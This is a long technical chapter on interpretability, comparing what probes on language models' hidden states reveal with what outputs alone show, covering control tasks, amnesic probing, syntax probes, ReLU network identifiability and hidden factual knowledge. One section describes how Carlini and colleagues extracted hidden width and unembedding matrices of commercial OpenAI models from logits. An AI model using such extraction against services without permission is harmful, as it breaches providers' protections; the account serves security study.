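Finally, a tester can apply a probe before the model has answered. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) studied two models that reasoned in writing about how to cross a grid before choosing to move up, down, left or right. To find out which move a model favored partway through, they stopped its reasoning and made it answer. They then trained probes to predict that move from the hidden state at the point where they had stopped the reasoning.

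For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was right 66% of the time at randomly chosen positions, compared with 25% by chance. At positions where a separate method suggested the model was close to writing a direction word, a probe trained on such positions was right 80% of the time. The figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were 35% and 50%. A tester who probed Qwen only at random positions could easily have concluded that the model had hardly begun to choose.

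A tester who sees only outputs could get the same forced answers if they can cut the model's reasoning short. But they would have to interrupt the model at every point of interest, whereas a trained probe can follow the reasoning as it happens.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising them. If "cabinet" is a noun in every training sentence, the probe can label it correctly just by recognising the word, even if the model's hidden states don't encode which words are nouns.

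To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task that only memorisation could solve. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "cabinet" might always have tag 17. No language model could have learned these tags from text. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for ELMo, in percent:

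| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored equally well on the real task, but the large neural network could memorise almost any tags it was given. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far less able to memorise. Training on fewer sentences also helped for parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

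Measuring selectivity can change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

Not everyone favors small probes. Belinkov cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. That is true, but the estimate may not be very interesting because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the whole sentence. It could work out the subject's number, for example, much as it would from the text. It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the information, and limiting the probe's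 size is one way to test this.

Control tasks work best for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design them for properties of whole sentences, such as grammaticality. Shuffled labels and tests just before an error are partial substitutes.

### When the model does not use the information

Even a selective probe shows only that information is decodable. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where some property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states.

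To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it and see what happens to the output. A linear probe's weights define a direction w in the space of hidden states, and this formula removes whatever lies along it:

new hidden state = h − (h · w ÷ w · w) × w

Removing the component of the hidden state h = (3, 4) along the probe's direction w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The model then finishes its computation from this new hidden state, with the same input and weights. If its predictions get worse, and removing a different component of the same size does less harm, the researcher has evidence that the model relied on the property. The probe's accuracy alone could not provide this evidence, because measuring it doesn't test how changing the hidden state affects the model's predictions.

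In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the directions that linear probes used to predict a property from BERT's final hidden states. Removing one direction is rarely enough, so they trained a probe, removed its directions and trained another, until a linear probe could do no better than guess the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 57% of masked words correctly.

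| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
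| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Probes identify the start of a phrase about as accurately as a word's broad part of speech. But removing parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by over 20 points more than the random control did, while removing phrase starts lowered it by less than one. When the input included the word BERT was predicting, removing phrase boundaries slightly improved accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Information that is useless at one layer can therefore still matter at another.

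They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. With only six properties, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can be accurate on a property the model does not use. Probes can also find information that a model does use. Belinkov cites a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's hidden states to improve the predictions of a probe for subject-verb agreement. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement.

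### What can spoil an intervention

The first row of the table shows how removal can go wrong. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so removing 820 directions left almost nothing to predict words from. Removing random directions did just as much damage, so the result doesn't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

Removing one property can also remove information about related ones. For example, a word's position in a sentence is loosely related to its grammatical role, so removing the role may remove some information about position too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that this makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the intended property. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), gentler interventions were generally more selective but removed the target less completely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with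 Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two methods that aim to remove a property more precisely.

A lack of effect can also be misleading. Elazar and colleagues' method removes only the information that a linear probe can find. Because later layers are nonlinear, the model may still recover the property from what remains.

A researcher can also replace a property's value with one from another sentence instead of removing the property. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), replacement tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removal tests the effect of losing it. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used replacement on three Pythia models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. "I know who the man liked" is a complete sentence because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the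 man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

They ran both sentences through the model and changed the second one's hidden state along a single direction a, of length 1:

new hidden state = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

Here b is the hidden state from the "that" sentence and s the one from the "who" sentence. If b = (1, 5), s = (4, 2) and a = (1, 0), the new state is (4, 5), with the first number from s and the second from b. An effective swap makes the model more likely to end the "that" sentence at "liked".

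Boguraev and colleagues found the direction by training it to change the model's prediction, so the doubt about probes learning the task applies here too. The direction might simply push the model towards a full stop. They therefore tested directions on constructions left out of the training, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They also used two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement. The other involved the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the answer depended on whether the verb needs an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not.

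In single-clause sentences, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out constructions than on either control. This is good evidence that the models use some of the same mechanisms for questions, relative clauses and similar constructions. These mechanisms did not seem to transfer between single-clause and two-clause sentences, so they are less general than a linguist's rule. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same technique to such constructions in several languages, including German and Dutch.

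### Tree probes and grammar scores in 32 models

If hidden states contain dependency trees, and models use those trees to get grammar right, then models with more accurate trees should do better on minimal pairs. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. The others were seven BERT-type models and four T5 models.

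Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on each model, using about 40,000 newspaper sentences. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, is a variant that can only rotate the hidden states and then stretch or shrink them along each axis. The third, the head word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. For each model, the researchers chose a layer where the probes did well, then measured how many links the probes recovered in BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

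A model with better hidden states might do well on both probes and minimal pairs for reasons unrelated to syntax. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe, which had to recover how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. They compared only words with the same part of speech so that the control would not pick up syntax.

They then fitted a straight line to the 32 models:

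BLiMP accuracy = intercept + slope × probe score + error

| Predictor | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control probe, at the structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control probe, at the head word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

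Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, minus a small penalty that can push it below zero. It was about 5% for the structural probe. The slope means that a model whose probe recovered 10 points more of the links scored 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant predictor was a control probe unrelated to syntax, and it also explained little of the variation.

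Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of 13 grammatical categories. The syntax probes were predictive only for anaphor agreement, the rule that makes "The girls saw themselves" correct and "The girls saw herself" wrong. There the structural probe explained 27% of the variation (p = 0.019) and the orthogonal probe 36% (p = 0.002). The probes predicted nothing about subject-verb agreement, where syntax trees should matter most.

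They give two reasons to distrust this exception. One or two of the many combinations of probes and categories may look significant by chance, even after a correction for multiple tests. Also, the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" and "broken", about equally well (p = 0.009), although it was not trained on anything similar. Both are good reasons for caution, but neither rules out a real effect. Adding the control probe to the analysis hardly changed the slope for anaphor agreement, so whatever the control probe measures does not explain that slope.

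Agarwal and colleagues ran a closer test on four of BLiMP's hardest sets. For each sentence pair, they checked whether the structural probe recovered the critical link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

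They also compared sentences within each model. If better trees helped a model judge the pairs, the probe should recover more links in sentences from pairs the model got right. This was significantly true for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets. They conclude that syntactic probing does not predict performance on minimal pairs, and that tests of behaviour remain the gold standard.

### How far the conclusion reaches

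A narrow spread of accuracies could hide a real relationship. Agarwal and colleagues note that BLiMP accuracy varied too little for the head word probe to predict much. If two scores correlate at 0.5 across a wide range of models, choosing models with half the spread in one score would reduce the correlation to about 0.28.

The structural probe's figures imply that same correlation. With 32 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the regression rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. The true uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models belong to the same few families.

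The BLiMP scores may also add noise. Eleven models had to be scored with pseudo-log-likelihoods, which are not strictly comparable with the other models' log-probabilities. Three of the eleven are versions of ELECTRA trained to detect replaced words rather than predict masked ones, so it is unclear what their scores measure.

A narrow spread in accuracy cannot explain the result of the test of critical links, because accuracies on the hardest sets varied widely. But a match rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the probe recovers the link in half of the sentences and the model passes 90% of the pairs, the match rate must fall between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are related. Comparing the model's accuracy on sentences with and without the recovered link would be more informative. The comparison of sentences within each model comes closer to this and also found little, so it is probably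 the strongest part of the case.

The choice of trees also matters. Agarwal and colleagues used Universal Dependencies, which links a subject to the main verb. In "The plays have alarmed her", it links "plays" to "alarmed", although "have" is the word that must agree. They dropped such sentences from the test of critical links, which left 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets. They kept them in the overall regression, which also gave the link between "the" and its noun as much weight as the link between subject and verb. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), probes did worst on links between distant words and on deeply nested links, which hard agreement sentences often test.

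Even a perfect syntax tree would not be enough to choose the right verb, because the link from "prints" to "aggravate" identifies the subject but not its number. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, gives an example from BERT. When a singular subject had a plural verb, the probe still placed the two close together, so BERT's hidden states contained the right link even though the verb was wrong.

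Timing is another problem for the 21 models that process text from left to right. They predict "aggravate" or "aggravates" from the hidden state at "vase", before they process the verb. The probe uses the hidden state at "aggravate", which the model computes afterwards. A model could encode the link at the verb without having used it to predict the verb.

So the results count mainly against one theory of how models store syntax. In that theory, the distances between hidden states match the distances in a dependency tree, and good grammar depends on that match. There are other theories. For example, *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone were not designed to represent the type and direction of a link, and proposes a probe that also uses angles.

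Some linguists doubt that trees are the right place to start. They describe grammar as a collection of constructions, patterns such as "so big that it fell over" that pair a form with a meaning. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) measured how strongly such patterns shaped the predictions of eight small models. Models that did better on constructions also did better on the BabyLM benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.78. Rozner and colleagues masked input words and looked only at output probabilities, so their results do not show how the models store constructions. They also had no equivalent of Agarwal and colleagues' control probe, and better models may do better on both constructions and benchmarks.

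The experiments by Boguraev and colleagues are more direct evidence that hidden-state methods can find the syntax a model uses. Their three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) are also among the 32 that Agarwal and colleagues studied. Tree probes did not predict accuracy on questions and relative clauses, but changing a single learned direction in the three Pythia models' hidden states changed how they continued such sentences. Agarwal and colleagues could not have found this because they made no interventions. Nobody has yet shown that the strength of such a direction predicts which models do better on minimal pairs.

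## Whether inputs and outputs determine what is inside a network

In the 32 models that Agarwal and colleagues studied, grammar scores poorly predicted how the models stored syntax. Better probes might find a closer link, but in principle two systems can respond identically to every input and still work differently inside.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers store in it every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it no more intelligent than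 a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one is told. The machine has that capacity, so anyone who agrees that it isn't intelligent has to give up the view. Whatever "intelligent" means, a lookup table and a system that composes its replies could give the same reply to every input, so a tester could not deduce which process produced the replies even from a complete record of them.

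The replies can still be good evidence that a system isn't looking up its answers in a table. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could build a table that large, so a tester who has a long, unscripted conversation with a real system can rule it out. But the tester is relying partly on knowledge of how large the system could be, which the replies alone don't show. The argument is much weaker for a short, fixed test. A table of answers to 1,000 published minimal pairs would fit into almost any model, so a tester needs new sentences to rule it out.

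### AND and XOR in small networks

The same problem arises in networks small enough to check by hand. The networks below take two numbers, x1 and x2, and use units that compute ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

- Network A has one hidden unit, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and outputs h1.
- Network B adds a second hidden unit, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), but gives it an outgoing weight of zero. It therefore also outputs h1.
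- Network C uses both h1 and h2, and adds a unit u = ReLU(h2 − 2h1) in a second hidden layer. It outputs (h2 − u) ÷ 2.

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h2 − 2h1 | u | Output of A and B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

On binary inputs (the first four rows), all three networks compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The column for h2 − 2h1 gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, so a linear probe on B's hidden layer can read XOR perfectly. A's hidden layer contains only h1, which is 0 for the first three inputs. No probe on it, however complex, can tell (0, 0) from (0, 1), so the best possible one gets XOR right for three of the four inputs. Yet A and B give the same output for every pair of numbers,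 so no query can tell them apart, and outputs therefore don't determine what a probe can decode from the hidden layer.

XOR can be decoded from B, but B does not use it. C does, because overwriting u with 0 on the input (0, 1) changes the output from 0 to 0.5. A tester limited to binary inputs could not tell C from A either. The two agree whenever x1 + x2 is at most 2, so no number of test points with coordinates between 0 and 1 would distinguish them, but a single query at (1.5, 1.5) does.

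That query shows that A and C compute different functions, but not that C contains XOR. Suppose a network D has hidden units ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), and outputs the first minus half of the second. D gives the same output as C for every pair of numbers. But on binary inputs, D's hidden state is (1, 0) when both inputs are 1 and (0, 0) otherwise, so XOR can't be decoded from it. Therefore, no number of queries to C can show that it uses XOR.

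Network A's formula, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), is also the definition of "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) uses this logic to describe when two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1. Apart from some degenerate networks, they do so exactly when a finite number of steps, each applying an axiom of the logic, turns one network into the other. Weights that aren't whole numbers require extra axioms. The two networks can differ in depth. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one, but both clip x to the range from 0 to 1.

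### When the function fixes the weights

For many other ReLU networks, the function nearly determines the weights. It can never determine them completely, because reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. So does rescaling a unit, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. Researchers call a network identifiable if reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change its weights without changing its function.

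Outputs can contain this much information because a unit usually creates a crease in the function where it switches on. Network A's output is flat where x1 + x2 is below 1 and slopes upwards above it. A tester who can query any point can find the line x1 + x2 = 1, and its equation gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common multiple. In deeper networks, creases from later layers bend where they cross creases from earlier ones, and the size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units.

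Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that these creases determine a fully connected network's architecture and the weights and biases of its hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem mainly requires that the function's slope change wherever a unit switches on or off and that the creases of any two connected units cross. It may not hold for a set of networks that has zero volume in the space of all possible weights. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, from outputs alone.

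Network B fails the first condition because its unit h2 has an outgoing weight of zero. The unit switches on at the line x1 + x2 = 0, but this leaves no crease in the network's output.

A network can also fail to be identifiable when every unit leaves a crease. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair:

first network = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

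second network = ReLU(2 − x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

Both networks have creases along the same three lines, but each unit in the second is on exactly where its counterpart in the first is off. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the first network's output minus the second's is (x1 + x2 − 2) + (−x1 − 1) + (−x2 − 1) + 4, which is always 0.

The hidden states are nevertheless very different. The first network's hidden state is (0, 0, 0) on all four binary inputs, so a probe could learn nothing about the input from it. The second network's hidden states are (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 2), and a linear probe could read both x1 and x2 from them. Unlike B, neither network has an idle unit, since every unit affects the output for some inputs.

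This pair depends on an exact cancellation, and changing one outgoing weight slightly in both networks would break that cancellation. Ramakrishnan proved that in networks with one hidden layer, identifiable settings of the weights are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any setting.

In deeper networks, different weights can produce the same outputs, and small changes to the weights don't always remove this freedom. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so the unit never switches on, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes this and several other mechanisms, including one in which two connected units are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.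 The paper's experiments with randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance of a network being identifiable falls towards 0 as depth increases, but rises towards 1 as the width and the number of inputs increase together.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026) proves a much more general theorem. It covers every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers each have a width of at least two. Each such architecture has an open set of identifiable parameters, meaning that some identifiable network remains identifiable after any small enough change to its weights. Earlier theorems covered fewer architectures, or showed only that a network was unique among those meeting the same conditions.

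Grillo and Montúfar first proved uniqueness among generic parameters, a class that excludes exact coincidences such as Ramakrishnan's cancellation. They then showed that, for some open set, no other parameters give the same function either. One consequence is that the maximum number of independent ways to alter the function by small changes to the weights equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each unit has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which has nine parameters, the maximum is seven.

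The theorem covers Network B's architecture but not B itself. An identifiable network has to be minimal, which means that no network with fewer units computes the same function. B is not minimal because A computes the same function with one fewer unit. C and D can both be written with two hidden layers of two units each, an architecture the theorem also covers. But they fall outside the generic class because their first-layer units all depend on the same sum, x1 + x2.

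Coincidences like this can also hide the order of a computation. Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that all compute min(0, max(x2 − x1 + 1, −x2)), a function with three creases that meet at a point. Each network produces a different one of the three creases in its first layer and the other two in its second. Outputs alone could not show which layer produced which crease.

Even minimal networks are not always identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of minimal networks in which two units of the last hidden layer are always on. The weights can mix the two units' signals in one layer and unmix them in the next in infinitely many ways without changing the function. A linear probe on the pair would do equally well in every version, but a single unit could represent something different in each.

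The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. Grillo and Montúfar don't establish how large the identifiable set is within each architecture, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical trained network is identifiable. Identifiability is also defined only among networks of the same shape. Adding a unit that doesn't affect the output to an identifiable network produces a larger network that computes the same function but may contain more decodable information.

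### What logits reveal about the last layer

These theorems don't apply to commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why methods built for ReLU networks don't work on them. Language models contain attention and normalisation, they are far larger, and their outputs have limited precision. They also take tokens as input, so a tester can't move an input gradually across a crease. A model's outputs can still reveal part of its last layer.

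The unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into logits, limits how freely the logits can vary. Suppose the final hidden state has only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens whose columns in the matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are then a, b and a + b for every prompt, so they can vary in only two independent ways. Similarly, if a model has 50,000 tokens and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, its logits all lie in a space of at most 2,048 dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the logits normally fill that space, and its dimension gives the width of the final hidden state.

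In 2024, Carlini and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's commercial models with the company's approval. They found that ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For under $20, they also recovered both models' unembedding matrices up to a linear transformation, which outputs cannot determine. They recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole unembedding matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed what their services return to make such recovery harder.

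When Carlini and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Small, an open model whose hidden states have 768 numbers, it reported 757. They traced the difference to the model itself, whose final hidden states effectively use only 757 dimensions. The other 11, like the idle unit in Network B, left no sign in the outputs.

Probing the last layer adds very little for a tester who can see every logit. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, as it normally does, the final hidden state after normalisation is a linear function of the logits, so a linear classifier trained on the logits can do anything a linear probe on that state can. Log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary are nearly as good, since they differ from the logits only by a constant. Earlier layers are different because later steps may discard some of their information before it reaches the output.

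### The same image from differently organised networks

Networks A to D are artificial, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, May 2025) presents a pair that nobody designed by hand. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. The activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

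The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by choosing which ones to breed from, without a set target. It produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network to a standard layered form, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. The trained copy's skull looked the same as the original.

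Their hidden units looked very different. In the evolved network, the left and right sides of the skull matched from the early layers on, and particular units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides matched only in the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in separate pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

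Changing the weights made the difference visible in the output. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink while the rest of the image stayed orderly, whereas doing so in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print but published the full set. They found similar differences for two other Picbreeder images, and the disorder persisted when they trained ordinary ReLU networks.

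The comparison shows that ordinary training can closely reproduce a network's outputs without reproducing its internal organisation. This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, which require exactly equal outputs over a continuous range of inputs. Three images are too few to show how common the difference in organisation is. The difference may also depend on the unusual way Picbreeder's visitors found the original networks.

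For language models, the evidence is much thinner. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They conclude that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different objects. The answers show that the kind of object mattered, but GPT-3 could also have used the same method for both sums and made errors on the second because the animal words disrupted it.

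Kumar and colleagues also argue that a larger model could stop making such errors and still be fractured inside. The skull networks illustrate how this could happen, but correct answers to sums could neither confirm nor refute it. Someone would have to examine the larger model's hidden states or weights. This matters in practice because, if language models resemble the skull networks in this respect, two models that now give the same answers could respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

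### What a finite set of questions establishes

The identifiability theorems assume that the tester knows the function exactly, usually for every possible input. Real testers have a limited number of answers, each with limited precision.

Limited precision alone can hide a large internal difference. Suppose the first unit's outgoing weight in both of Ramakrishnan's networks is 1.01 instead of 1. The cancellation is then no longer exact, and both networks become identifiable, so a tester with exact outputs could in principle recover their weights. But the two outputs differ by only 0.01 × (x1 + x2 − 2). For inputs between 0 and 1, both outputs round to −6.0, although the hidden states are as different as before.

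*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) cites a more general result that applies to any architecture with at least three units in its first hidden layer. The outputs of a series of such networks can approach 0 everywhere while the weights needed to produce those outputs grow without limit. Two networks with almost the same outputs can therefore have very different weights.

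The number of questions matters too. For any number k, a network that outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + k × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) computes AND on binary inputs, so the four binary questions cannot determine k. The answer at (1.5, 1.5) is 2 + k, so one more question is enough to find k, but only if the tester already knows that the network has this form. Otherwise, infinitely many other functions still fit all five answers.

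Some theorems make assumptions of this kind precise. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition, two networks with the same architecture that agree on part of the input space agree everywhere. They also describe earlier work by others on when a well-chosen finite set of inputs can distinguish a network from others with similar weights. This depends on a condition on the network's weights, which a tester with only black-box access can't check. Grillo and Montúfar list identification from finite data as an open problem.

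A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so a test of 1,000 questions covers almost none of them. The test can still rule out any mechanism that would have given a different answer to even one question. A tester deciding between two particular mechanisms therefore learns more from a few inputs on which their outputs differ than from thousands on which they agree. For example, the query at (1.5, 1.5) distinguishes A from C. C and D give the same output on every input, so a tester would have to look at their hidden units to tell them apart.

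## Outputs and hidden states tested on the same questions

Two networks can give identical outputs and still differ inside, but testers more often want to know how much information about the right answer they miss by seeing only a model's outputs. Researchers measure this by asking one model a set of questions and scoring it twice, once from its outputs and once from its hidden states. The gap between the two scores ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending heavily on which outputs the tester uses.

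### Ranking the answers to a factual question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave "hidden knowledge" an exact definition. One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, because the model might answer correctly on another try. They therefore score many candidate answers to the same question and count how often a correct one beats an incorrect one:

K = correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all correct-incorrect pairs

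Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave its preferred answer to every question and then 1,000 random samples. Another language model judged which answers were correct. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

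The researchers used three external scores. The simplest is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "True". The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. They trained the probe on a separate set of about 2,000 questions.

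One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for six candidates, which form eight correct-incorrect pairs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
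| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. The length adjustment moves "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo", which adds one more incorrectly ranked pair. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five correct pairs out of eight. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which counts as a miss. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

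However, the probe's scores are all below 0.5, so a tester who used a cutoff of 0.5 to judge each answer separately would have rejected both correct answers. K is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores.

For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher average K than any external score. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

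On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. This is unlikely to be luck if there were many wrong candidates. With 100 wrong candidates, a random scorer would rank the reference answer first on only about 1% of questions.

Turning this information into better answers was harder. The models' preferred answers were right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's pick was right 32.0% of the time, but a real user would not have those answers to add.

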